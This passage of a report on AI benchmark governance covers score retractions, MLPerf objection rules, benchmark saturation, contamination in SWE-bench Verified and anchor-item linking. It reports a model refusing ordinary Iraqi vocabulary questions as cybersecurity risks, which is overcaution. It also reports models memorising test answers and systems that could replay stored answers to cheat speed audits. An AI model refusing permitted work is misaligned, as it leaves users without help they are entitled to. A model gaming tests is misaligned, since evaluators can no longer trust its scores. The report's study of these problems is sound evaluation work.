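The team publicly retracted both runs. Each Mizan run has a certificate, a digital fingerprint that lets readers check that nobody has altered the published score. The team kept the certificates for the two bad runs on display, marked as revoked. It then improved its software and retested all 27 models, so that it treated the two corrected models the same as the rest. The models' overall scores changed by only 0.5 points on average between the two rounds, and by about 1.2 at most.

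Mizan's team retracts a run only if the measurement failed. If a newer run replaces a sound one, both stay in the record.

The same records gave reason to question the scoring rule. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a perfect score in Modern Standard Arabic but came 16th overall, and did much worse on Iraqi vocabulary than two other Anthropic models. The records showed seven empty answers, and the model left the same seven empty in three separate runs. When the team sent those questions directly to Anthropic's service, it labelled each reply a refusal on cybersecurity grounds. The questions were about the meaning of everyday words such as "khosh" ("good").

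Mizan retries after temporary faults but counts repeated refusals as wrong, so the score did not change. Six of the refusals were among the 50 vocabulary and grammar questions. The model got nearly all of the other 44 right, so excluding the six would raise its score on the Iraqi track from 77.3 to roughly 81, close to the 82.0 and 83.1 of the other two Anthropic models. The rule is defensible for a test of usefulness, because a user who gets no answer is no better off than one who gets a wrong answer, but it is less suitable for a test of whether a model knows Iraqi Arabic.

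However, Mizan's own team found the faults, and its members also belong to the national team set up to build an Iraqi language model. If that model is tested on the benchmark, developers of competing models will have good reason to want someone independent to settle disputes.

### Disputing the claim when the score is right

A challenger can accept that every answer was marked correctly and still dispute what the total score means. For example, bAbI Task 15 is a set of questions meant to test basic deduction. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. If the items tested only deduction, the groups should have had nothing to do with the animal in the answer. But all 240 items with the answer "sheep"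 fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, even though the answer key may be correct for every item.

Some objections to a claim need no new data. Zhao and Wei match each kind of evidence about recruitment software to the strongest claim it can support. Evidence that software reads the fields of a CV correctly does not show that it can find all the suitable candidates, and evidence that an agent completes its recruiting tasks does not show that it selects people validly. An employer could therefore dispute a vendor's claim by pointing to the missing evidence, and the vendor would then have to supply it or make a weaker claim.

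### The records a challenger needs

Most of these objections would be impossible with only a table of totals. At a minimum, a challenger needs:

- **Item-level results**, to see where the models differ and recalculate their scores after a correction.
- **Transcripts**, to tell a refusal or a crash from a wrong answer.
- **Configuration files**, to repeat a run under the same conditions.
- **A report of limits**, to compare what the evaluator claims with what the test can support.

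*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper from April 2026, argues that evaluators should release item-level data by default whenever law and ethics allow. The release would include the items, test conditions, answers and scores in a standard format. The paper's archive, OpenEval, stores the original item separately from the text the model received. This helps because the software can garble a sound item, for instance by cutting off the last answer option.

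Item-level results also help reviewers find suspicious items before anyone complains. For each item, they can calculate its discrimination:

discrimination = correlation between the models' scores on this item and their total scores on all the other items

Discrimination should normally be positive, because models that do well on the rest of the test should also do better on the item. If strong models fail an item and weak ones pass it, the answer key may be wrong. The paper reports discrimination for 567 MMLU items, calculated from the results of 66 models. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. A low value is a reason to check an item but not to delete it, since the item may measure a different skill. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, which makes their results less independent than those of 66 people.

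In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute sets out the minimum that evaluators should disclose. They should explain a test's purpose and method, the model and settings used, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If a model grades the answers, they should also publish its version and instructions and state to what extent people checked its grades. This information would give someone challenging a result much of what they need, but the guidance does not ask evaluators to provide a way to receive objections or correct published results.

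Full release has three main drawbacks: leakage, cost and hazard. On leakage, the position paper argues that a public list of items lets developers remove them from training data and lets outsiders check whether they did. This works for honest developers, but the list also helps a developer that wants to train on the test. ISED warns that developers can use released items to generate similar ones for training, and concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the test to reduce the risk substantially.

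The paper also accepts hidden items, access for verified researchers and release after a fixed delay, but acknowledges that nobody has established how well these safeguards work. Another compromise would be to publish every model's score on every item, identifying each item by a code number and withholding the question. Outsiders could then compare models properly and spot items that poorly distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but they would need a reviewer with access to the questions to check the answer key.

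Cost is a weaker objection to sharing results than to maintaining a shared archive. Evaluators have already paid for the models' answers, so they only have to convert, check and upload them. The archive needs lasting funds for storage, corrections and support.

The hazard objection is the most serious, because a dataset on biological weapons could help someone make a weapon. For such tests, ISED advises evaluators to publish how they built and validated the dataset, along with a general description and possibly some harmless, made-up examples. They can share more with governments and other trusted bodies, and give developers the details they need to fix a weakness. Researchers without vetted access could still dispute the method or the claim, but not individual test items.

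### How competitors review one another in MLPerf

MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models, has one of the most detailed procedures for objections in AI testing. In the training tests, the score is the time a system takes to reach a set level of quality. Chip makers still take part. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* describes how the company entered five of the seven benchmarks in the November 2026 training round and published instructions for reproducing its results.

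*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes two main divisions that companies can enter. In the closed division, everyone uses the same AI model, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and software. In the open division, companies may change or retrain the model, but they must document how they departed from the closed-division rules.

The rules that MLPerf publishes, in a version from 2024, set out the process for a round:

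1. **Submission.** Companies register at least eight weeks ahead. By a common deadline, they upload their code, logs and a description of their system in encrypted form, so nobody sees a rival's results first.
2. **Objections (first week).** Submitters and the review committee can now see all the results and code, but the public cannot. Each company must review at least one other submission. An objection has to cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break.
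3. **Decisions (second week).** The accused company replies on Monday. The committee settles the easy cases on Tuesday, asks for information on the difficult ones and decides them on Thursday.
4. **Fixes (third week).** A company that loses must correct its submission. If the objector is not satisfied, the committee can accept the fix, or reject it and ask the company to withdraw the submission or move it to the open division. On Wednesday, every company has a last chance to withdraw any of its results.
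5. **Publication (fourth week).** MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, publishes all the results at the same time, and the code becomes public.

Some submissions also undergo an audit, with the findings due on the same day as the objections. In *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, Jiang (2022) describes the audit for tests of inference (running a model). The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the company's system and checks that the hardware and software match the submission. The auditor then chooses benchmarks to repeat, and the new results should normally be within 2% of the submitted ones. For phones and other mobile devices, auditors check every submission by running it on a factory-reset device, with a tolerance of 5% (*MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark*, 2020).

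Repeating a run would not expose every form of cheating. A system could store the answers to the test inputs and return them without doing the calculation, and it would be just as fast in the audit. Jiang suggests asking the company to damage the AI model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that uses the model should then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If the answers are still good, the system is probably not using the model.

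The committee tries to reach a consensus and, if it can't, votes, with one vote for each company that submitted results. A company may vote on an objection to its own submission. MLPerf defends this as a "balance of interests", since nearly all the committee's members compete with one another. This is reasonable in a round with 20 companies, where the challenged company has 5% of the votes, but not in a round with three. Letting a company vote on its own case also violates the requirement that someone other than the party under challenge should decide.

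The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% in total and does not affect the order of competitors, as long as the company corrects it next time. This prevents companies from using trivial faults to disqualify rivals. But MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* states that MLPerf's training results vary by roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others, so a single repeat run often cannot show whether a fault is below the 2% limit, and the committee has to judge from the code.

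Objections are harder to raise after publication. Any member of MLCommons can file one, but only if the submission broke the rules and correcting the violation would make the result more than 5% worse. At least four committee chairs screen the objection. If they accept it, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the company's response. MLCommons keeps a public log of results that it has changed or invalidated.

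MLCommons also regulates claims about MLPerf results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare an MLPerf result only with compatible MLPerf results, and require them to state differences such as the division or whether MLCommons has verified the result. Anyone who uses the results with the MLPerf trademark must follow these guidelines, which gives MLCommons some control over advertisements as well as scores.

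Language model benchmarks could adopt most of this timetable, especially the review before publication. The closed division would be harder to adopt. MLPerf's reviewers can inspect everything because all entrants use the same AI model, but in a language model test the model itself is the trade secret. Rivals could still inspect the settings, scaffold and transcripts. They should not see hidden test items, so a neutral reviewer would have to check any transcript that quotes one.

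MLPerf is also much less open to the public than to competitors. Its deliberations and votes are confidential, and the organisers later delete the private repository that holds the objections. A customer who is not an MLCommons member has no formal right to object.

### Who may object

Developers are usually best placed to dispute a run, because they know how their model should behave and can often tell when an evaluator has used the wrong settings. They also have a direct interest in the ranking. But a developer has no reason to report an error in its own favour, and may not want to report one that would embarrass a business partner.

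Outside researchers can fill some of this gap, as FutureHouse did for chemistry and biology. They do not need to be neutral if others can check their evidence. FutureHouse noticed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its own agent, but that is no reason to reject a citation that shows an answer key is wrong.

Outside researchers take on more risk when they test a commercial model directly. The terms of service often forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so a researcher who checks a safety score may lose their account or face legal action. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a "safe harbour". Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they do safety research in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find.

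This would help, but a voluntary promise protects researchers less if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith. An independent body could make that decision, and a leaderboard could require the promise from every developer that enters. Neither arrangement would necessarily protect a researcher from third parties or criminal law.

People affected by an AI system are more likely to notice when a test measures the wrong thing. In March 2026, 18 civil society groups wrote to NIST about its draft guidance on benchmarks. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which led the effort, had tried the guidance on language models that recommend homes. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when evaluators chose what to measure. A test can run perfectly and still miss racial steering,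 the practice of directing buyers towards or away from an area because of their race.

A housing group could gather evidence of racial bias by asking a model to recommend homes for many pairs of buyers who have the same income and preferences but differ in race. If the recommendations differ consistently, the group can dispute a claim that the model treats buyers fairly, even if the model scores well on a general bias benchmark. Such groups can also help find errors in test runs. NFHA found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates by reading raw data that automated scoring had passed over.

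The letter asks NIST to test for discrimination, develop benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, and recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. It does not ask for a procedure for tenants or home buyers to object to the evaluation itself. Without one, the evaluator decides whether their evidence matters.

It makes sense to let anyone dispute an item, because whether its answer key is correct doesn't depend on who objects. The same applies to a run, although outsiders will often need the organiser to provide the logs. The organiser should seek objections to the scoring rule and the claim from people who depend on the result, since they may not know the test exists.

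### Floods of objections and selective objections

An open process could attract more objections than referees can handle. If each objection takes an hour to check, a developer that objects to all 500 items in a test creates 500 hours of work and may delay a rival's result. MLPerf keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often its members file weak objections, but its rules include sensible defences. Objectors must cite specific code and a specific rule and file by a deadline, and several companies can join one objection instead of filing copies.

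Organisers could also limit each party's failed objections, for example to 20 per round. Successful objections would not count towards the limit, so a developer that finds 25 real errors could report them all, while one that objects at random would soon have to stop. This is fairer than a deposit, which a large company would hardly notice but a tenants' group might be unable to pay.

Requiring each objection to change the score by a minimum amount is riskier. On a 500-item test, one item changes a score by only 0.2 points, so a 2-point minimum would have excluded all 25 objections in the example of A and B, although together they reversed the order. MLPerf avoids this problem by adding up the effects of a submission's faults and considering whether they change the ranking.

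Selective objections are harder to prevent because each one may be correct, even if together they favour the objector's model. Suppose the three wrong keys that B matched were among the 15 that A matched. If A's developer objects only to the 10 faulty items that A missed and the organisers remove them, A leads with 470/490 to B's 465/490 (95.9% to 94.9%). If B's developer instead objects only to the 22 faulty items that B missed, B leads with 465/478 to A's 458/478 (97.3% to 95.8%).

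If both developers object, the organisers find 22 of the 25 errors. Neither developer has a reason to report the other three, where both models matched the wrong key. These errors do not change the gap between A and B, but they lower the score of a third model that gave the right answers, so its developer would have good reason to object. A wider range of challengers therefore makes selective objections less harmful.

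Organisers should not rely on this alone. When several objections succeed, they should check the rest of the test, starting with items by the same author or with unusually low discrimination. A random sample of the items that most models got "right" is also worth checking, though it may miss rare errors. In the example, A and B both matched the key on roughly 450 items, and a random sample of 50 would have only about a 30% chance of including any of the three items with wrong keys. The referees should not know which models would gain from a correction.

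## Revising and retiring a benchmark without losing comparability

Every successful objection changes a benchmark a little, so models tested before and after the correction have not taken quite the same test. A benchmark also becomes less useful as models approach the top score, items leak into training data, and people change how they use the systems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives an example from November 2025, when Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because newer models increasingly exceeded it.

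### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025 and was saturated 14 months later. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems, and each spent weeks on research before turning the result into one question with a checkable answer. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) covers the tier's history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Two of the scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

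| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | about 5% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two halves of the table are not on the same scale. OpenAI had found more errors than it expected while testing its models, so Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier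 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. Two of these are public, so official scores now use the other 41.

Epoch AI kept the version 1 results on a separate page labelled "old" and did not convert them. This avoids a false comparison but doesn't show how much of the rise came from the revision. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on version 1, solving 18 of the 48 private problems. If it had failed all seven of the problems that were later removed, removing them would raise its score to 18/41, or 44%. If it had also given good answers to all 12 of the faulty problems but received no credit, its corrected score would be 30/41, or 73%. Much of the jump from 38% to 83% could therefore come from the revision. The revision cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, because the same generous assumptions would lift the best launch score only to about 34%.

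### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/(standard error of the difference)

saturation = e^(−R²)

The result is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the error. It was at least 0.7, which they call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

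This count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items in the standard error with its square root. On a 500-item test where the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95%, their formula gives a saturation score of 0.89, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.07, which counts as low. When they used the ordinary version, more than 80% of the benchmarks changed category, mostly to a neighbouring one, but their order stayed much the same.

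Tests written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Hidden items made no measurable difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of the benchmarks had them. Hiding items also doesn't make them harder.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, more because of leaks and faulty grading than because scores had reached a ceiling. It had released the benchmark in August 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the models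 or the test were responsible.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. Another 5.1% had other faults.

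The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, but that is the percentage of audited problems only. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because an audit of problems that a model fails will miss tests that accept incorrect code. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%.

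OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for remembered details, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions, and Gemini reproduced a problem's description and exact fix when given only its ID number. This is strong evidence of contamination. But OpenAI published examples without reporting how often this happened, so the examples don't show how many points contamination added to scores. This evidence doesn't establish OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development.

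OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, human engineers judged 249 to be, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and a model may pass others by guessing or remembering what the tests require.

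Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's authors, though not replying directly to the audit, rejects the argument that tests built from public code are invalid because models have trained on the answers, pointing out that scores start near 0%. This is a good reply to the claim that public data makes a test worthless from the start, since the fixes were already online when early models failed. But it does not explain the recall that OpenAI found in newer models or address tests that reject correct code.

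### Who should decide

A developer can stop reporting its own scores on a test, but it should not decide whether the test stays in the public record, because it competes in the ranking. The Decoder notes that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source models, so a leading company may gain by retiring it. OpenAI's conduct does not fit this motive especially well, since it named its own model among those that had memorised answers and later admitted that its chosen replacement was faulty. Still, readers should be able to tell which test to trust without guessing at a company's motives.

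The benchmark's maintainers are not neutral either, since their reputation is tied to the test. Under a fairer procedure, any developer could submit evidence, the maintainers could respond, and an outside referee would decide using rules published in advance. The developer's evidence would still matter a great deal, because few others can afford to run every problem 64 times.

### Version numbers and old models

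Benchmarks can use numbered releases and a change log, as software projects do, so that people know which version they have, but the log also needs to explain what happened to earlier scores. Epoch AI's log entry for version 1.1.4, dated 23 January 2026, is a good example. It describes two faulty problems in Tier 4. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI marked the stored answers again and gave credit to five models. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the stored answers could not be reused. Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%, and two of them solved it.

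The 10% cut-off saved money but was slightly unfair to weaker models, which had no chance to gain the extra 2.1 points. The tenfold increase in the token limit was a bigger change. Epoch AI re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models and numbered the release 1.1.0. A reader who compared one of those models with an older one would have been comparing scores obtained under different token limits. Numbering the release 2.0.0 would have made this clearer. Organisers could change the first number only when old and new totals are not comparable, and use the later numbers for all other changes.

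If organisers only remove items, they can recalculate every old total from the item-level results. Most other changes require new runs, which become impossible once a company withdraws an old model from service. Organisers can prepare by running both the old and new versions of the benchmark on the same models while those models are still available. They should include some open-weight models, because anyone can keep the files and run them years later. A company may also update a model without changing its name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which puts benchmark results from 2024 to 2026 on one scale, treats each such update as a separate model.

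### Linking two versions with anchor items

Examination boards have a similar problem. They need new questions every year, but a mark should mean the same thing from one year to the next. They usually repeat some questions, called anchor items, and use them to connect the two years' scales.

In the Rasch model, only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so each analysis can put its zero anywhere. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items in both its old and new versions. Their average difficulty is 0.2 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. The items have not changed. They look easier only because the new scale has its zero at a harder point, perhaps because the organisers added harder items. The correction is:

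shift = old average − new average = 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7

The organisers add 0.7 to every ability and difficulty measured on the new test. A model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.7 on the old one. Its chance of answering an average anchor item correctly is about 82% on either scale, because its ability exceeds the item's difficulty by 1.5 on both (1.0 − (−0.5) on the new scale and 1.7 − 0.2 on the old).

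*Chapter 9 Equating Tests. Part 2*, a guide to educational measurement, works through the same calculation after dropping one very easy anchor whose difficulty was hard to estimate. *Equating/Linking with Anchors* describes another method, which fixes the anchors at their old difficulties and calculates everything else from them, so there is no shift to work out.

The shift has its own margin of error. If the shifts of individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.05 with 100 anchors and 0.16 with 10. This error moves all the new models' scores up or down together, so it affects comparisons between old and new models but not comparisons among the new ones.

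Adding a constant is also not enough if the units differ in size. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems scored on two versions of METR's time horizon measure. On a logarithmic scale, each step on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 steps on version 1.1 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Two systems whose horizons differed by a factor of 16 on the old version would therefore differ by a factor of about 28 on the new one. Organisers can correct for this by multiplying the logarithmic scores by a factor as well as adding a constant, but seven systems are too few to estimate that factor precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in unit size would take about 31 systems.

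METR's two versions have tested systems in common as well as a method. AI testers have an advantage over examination boards here, because a stored model can answer every item in both versions without changing, while a pupil can't sit every paper and learns between one year and the next. For this reason, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models instead of shared items to connect separate parts of a benchmark. The models need to range widely in ability, because one that fails every item on the new version provides very little information about how the scales relate.

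### What leaked anchors do to the link

Anchor items stay in use longer than other items, so they have more time to leak. Suppose that 20 of the 100 anchors have leaked, and that all the new models find those 20 easier by 2 units than they otherwise would. The anchors' average difficulty on the new scale falls from −0.5 to −0.9 if the other new items fix its zero. The shift becomes:

0.2 − (−0.9) = 1.1

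Every new model's score is now 0.4 units too high. A new model that would answer half of a set of old items correctly appears able to answer 60% of them. The leak makes progress since the old version look faster than it was, even on items that nobody leaked. The ranking among the new models does not change, so nothing on the leaderboard looks wrong.

The organisers can often find the problem by calculating each anchor's shift separately. Here the sound anchors have shifts of around 0.7 and the leaked ones around 2.7, so the organisers can drop the leaked anchors or use the median shift, which is much less sensitive to them. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) goes further by screening out anchors with unstable estimates, giving more weight to anchors with more responses, and carrying the uncertainty of the link into the final results.

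These methods work only while most anchors are sound. If 80 of the 100 had leaked, the 20 good ones would look like the outliers, and if all had leaked equally, comparing anchors would not reveal it. Organisers can check for this by running stored models whose training ended before either version existed, since those models cannot have memorised the items. If linking through the old models gives a shift of 0.7 and linking through the anchors gives 1.1, leakage is the likely explanation. Organisers also have to keep the anchors secret until the next link is complete, which limits how much they can publish when they renew the hidden items.

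### Retirement rules fixed in advance

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to set out, when they design a test, how they will revise, expand or retire it. As with scoring rules, they should do this before anyone knows the ranking. The thresholds in the table are examples, and the right values depend on the test.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | In two rounds running, the top five models are statistically tied and within 3 points of the highest achievable score | Stop ranking models by it |
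| Errors | More than 5% of a random sample of items are faulty | Suspend the ranking, audit every item and publish a new version |
| Leakage | A model recites hidden items, or scores clearly higher on old items than on equally hard new ones | Replace the affected items and mark the earlier scores |
| Changed use | An annual review finds that the tasks no longer resemble the work people give the systems | Narrow the claim or design a new test |

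The saturation rule needs both conditions because five models could be tied at 10% on a test that is too hard for all of them, and the test might separate them again a year later. The rule also refers to the highest *achievable* score because faulty items lower it. Models would never reach a fixed ceiling of 95% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 82 impossible problems, unless they had seen the answers. The error rule requires a random sample because items that models fail are more likely to be faulty than the rest.

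After retiring a saturated benchmark, organisers can keep running it as a minimum standard if its items are valid. Saturation may then show that models have mastered the task. A new model that scored 80% where all its rivals score 98% would have a problem worth investigating.

One objection to such rules is that frequent replacement destroys trends and favours developers with the resources to adapt. The concern about trends is largely right. Someone who followed OpenAI's advice on coding benchmarks in 2026 would have changed tests once, then lost the replacement within the year. Linking can repair part of the trend, but each link adds error, which can become large after several links.

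Both new and old benchmarks can favour developers with more resources. A large company can put a team on a new benchmark in its first week, while a university group may need months. An old benchmark favours whoever has had the most time and money to tune models to it. Organisers can reduce the advantage on a new version by publishing the rules and practice items several months before the first official round, and by running the old version alongside it for a while. They should correct errors quickly, but replace a whole test only when it meets a published condition for replacement.

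### The cost of upkeep and what happens without it

The host of *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast with two of its benchmark developers, puts the cost of building new benchmarks at millions of dollars. Figures for maintenance are scarce, but the amount of work involved gives some idea of the cost. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, or 1,430 reviews in total. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the reviews alone would cost $143,000.

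Linking two versions of a benchmark by running older models can also be expensive. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a successor to the saturated tier, with 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had a budget of up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the full set. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none. Running 30 older models to link two versions of such a test would cost up to $612,000, and nearly all of them would probably score zero, making their scores useless for linking.

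AI can reduce some of this work. One of the developers on the podcast guessed that it doubled their speed. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the supervised agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, so an audit that relies on them may miss more.

Upkeep often depends on the people who wrote the test, who may have moved on to another project or employer. Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards are not updated regularly and leave out new models. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of that whole benchmark. The auditor judged 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable, reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. Outsiders can copy and fix a public benchmark, but then several versions circulate under similar names. They can't copy or fix a hidden test if only its authors hold the items.

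Benchmark maintainers could name a successor organisation at launch and deposit the items, grader, stored answers and change log there. They could also set an expiry date. If nobody renewed the benchmark after a year, the leaderboard would mark it as unmaintained and stop accepting new scores until someone took responsibility for corrections.

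## Who writes, runs and pays for common standards

Whoever takes over maintaining a test also gains control of it. A common standard therefore depends on who writes the protocol, who runs it, who pays, who can object and what happens after a bad result. Governments, lawmakers, AI companies and independent evaluators have answered these questions in different ways.

### Government institutes

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The new name fits an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

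The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. METR expected one run of its example protocol to cost a few million dollars. If each run cost $3 million, the centre could pay for three a year and have $1 million left for all its other work.

Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and removed them within days because of earlier work for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The first departure illustrates a difficulty, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned it at a company that makes them. A government that excludes these people gains independence but loses expertise.

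The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics of its informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit AI companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened while the results stay unpublished. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

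In November, NIST released its draft guidance on uplift studies for public comment, as it had with AI 800-2 in January. Outsiders can therefore still object to the US government's proposed methods for testing models, but not to the results of its tests.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million, if the Associated Press comparison is right. It maintains Inspect and is coordinating the international network in 2026. Like the US centre, it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers and has no power of its own to stop a release.

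### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint tests to check whether its members get the same results. In the first, in October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The table gives the scores they obtained on GSM8K and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions. The scores come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

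| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences on GSM8K to how their software extracted the answers and how much text the model could produce. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points with no change to the model. The teams would probably not have found these causes from the total scores alone.

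The SQuAD2.0 results differed because the teams chose different prompts. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The US and British scores differed by 9.4 points, but their stated margins of error were 0.3 and 0.4, which clearly did not cover the effect of the prompt.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025) describes the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. In one half of the third exercise, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks invited the agent to commit fraud, and others gave it a chance to leak private information. Human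 annotators and two grading models then judged whether the agent had acted safely.

One grading model disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The annotators judged about 35% of the agents' runs to be safe, so a grader that marked every run unsafe would have disagreed with them on roughly 35% of tasks. In the worst languages, the grading models did no better. The grading models were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter.

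The human marks were not entirely reliable either, as annotators sometimes judged the same transcript differently. The institutes also found some tasks hard to classify, such as sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for such tasks before anyone marks them. Even if the institutes all used the same grader, they would still need a shared definition of safe behaviour to settle these disagreements.

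The other half of the exercise used hacking tasks. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from the same settings and changed one setting at a time. Neither a different agent prompt nor the removal of one tool had a significant effect, perhaps partly because the remaining tools could do much of what the missing one did. Higher temperatures lowered one model's performance but not the other's. One of the models ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling its token limit barely improved its results.

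The choice of prompt made a large difference in the 2024 test and almost none in the hacking test. Both exercises used too few models to show which settings matter in general, but they suggest that institutes should start from a shared baseline and vary the settings deliberately, because a single set-up would not reveal how much the result depends on it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its 2026 guidance mainly on the US draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST (2026) wrote in an update on the network that the US centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in these discussions. Other members presumably do the same for their own countries. AISI says the network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. The network appears to have no procedure for outsiders to challenge its guidance or its joint results.

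### Legal duties without a common test

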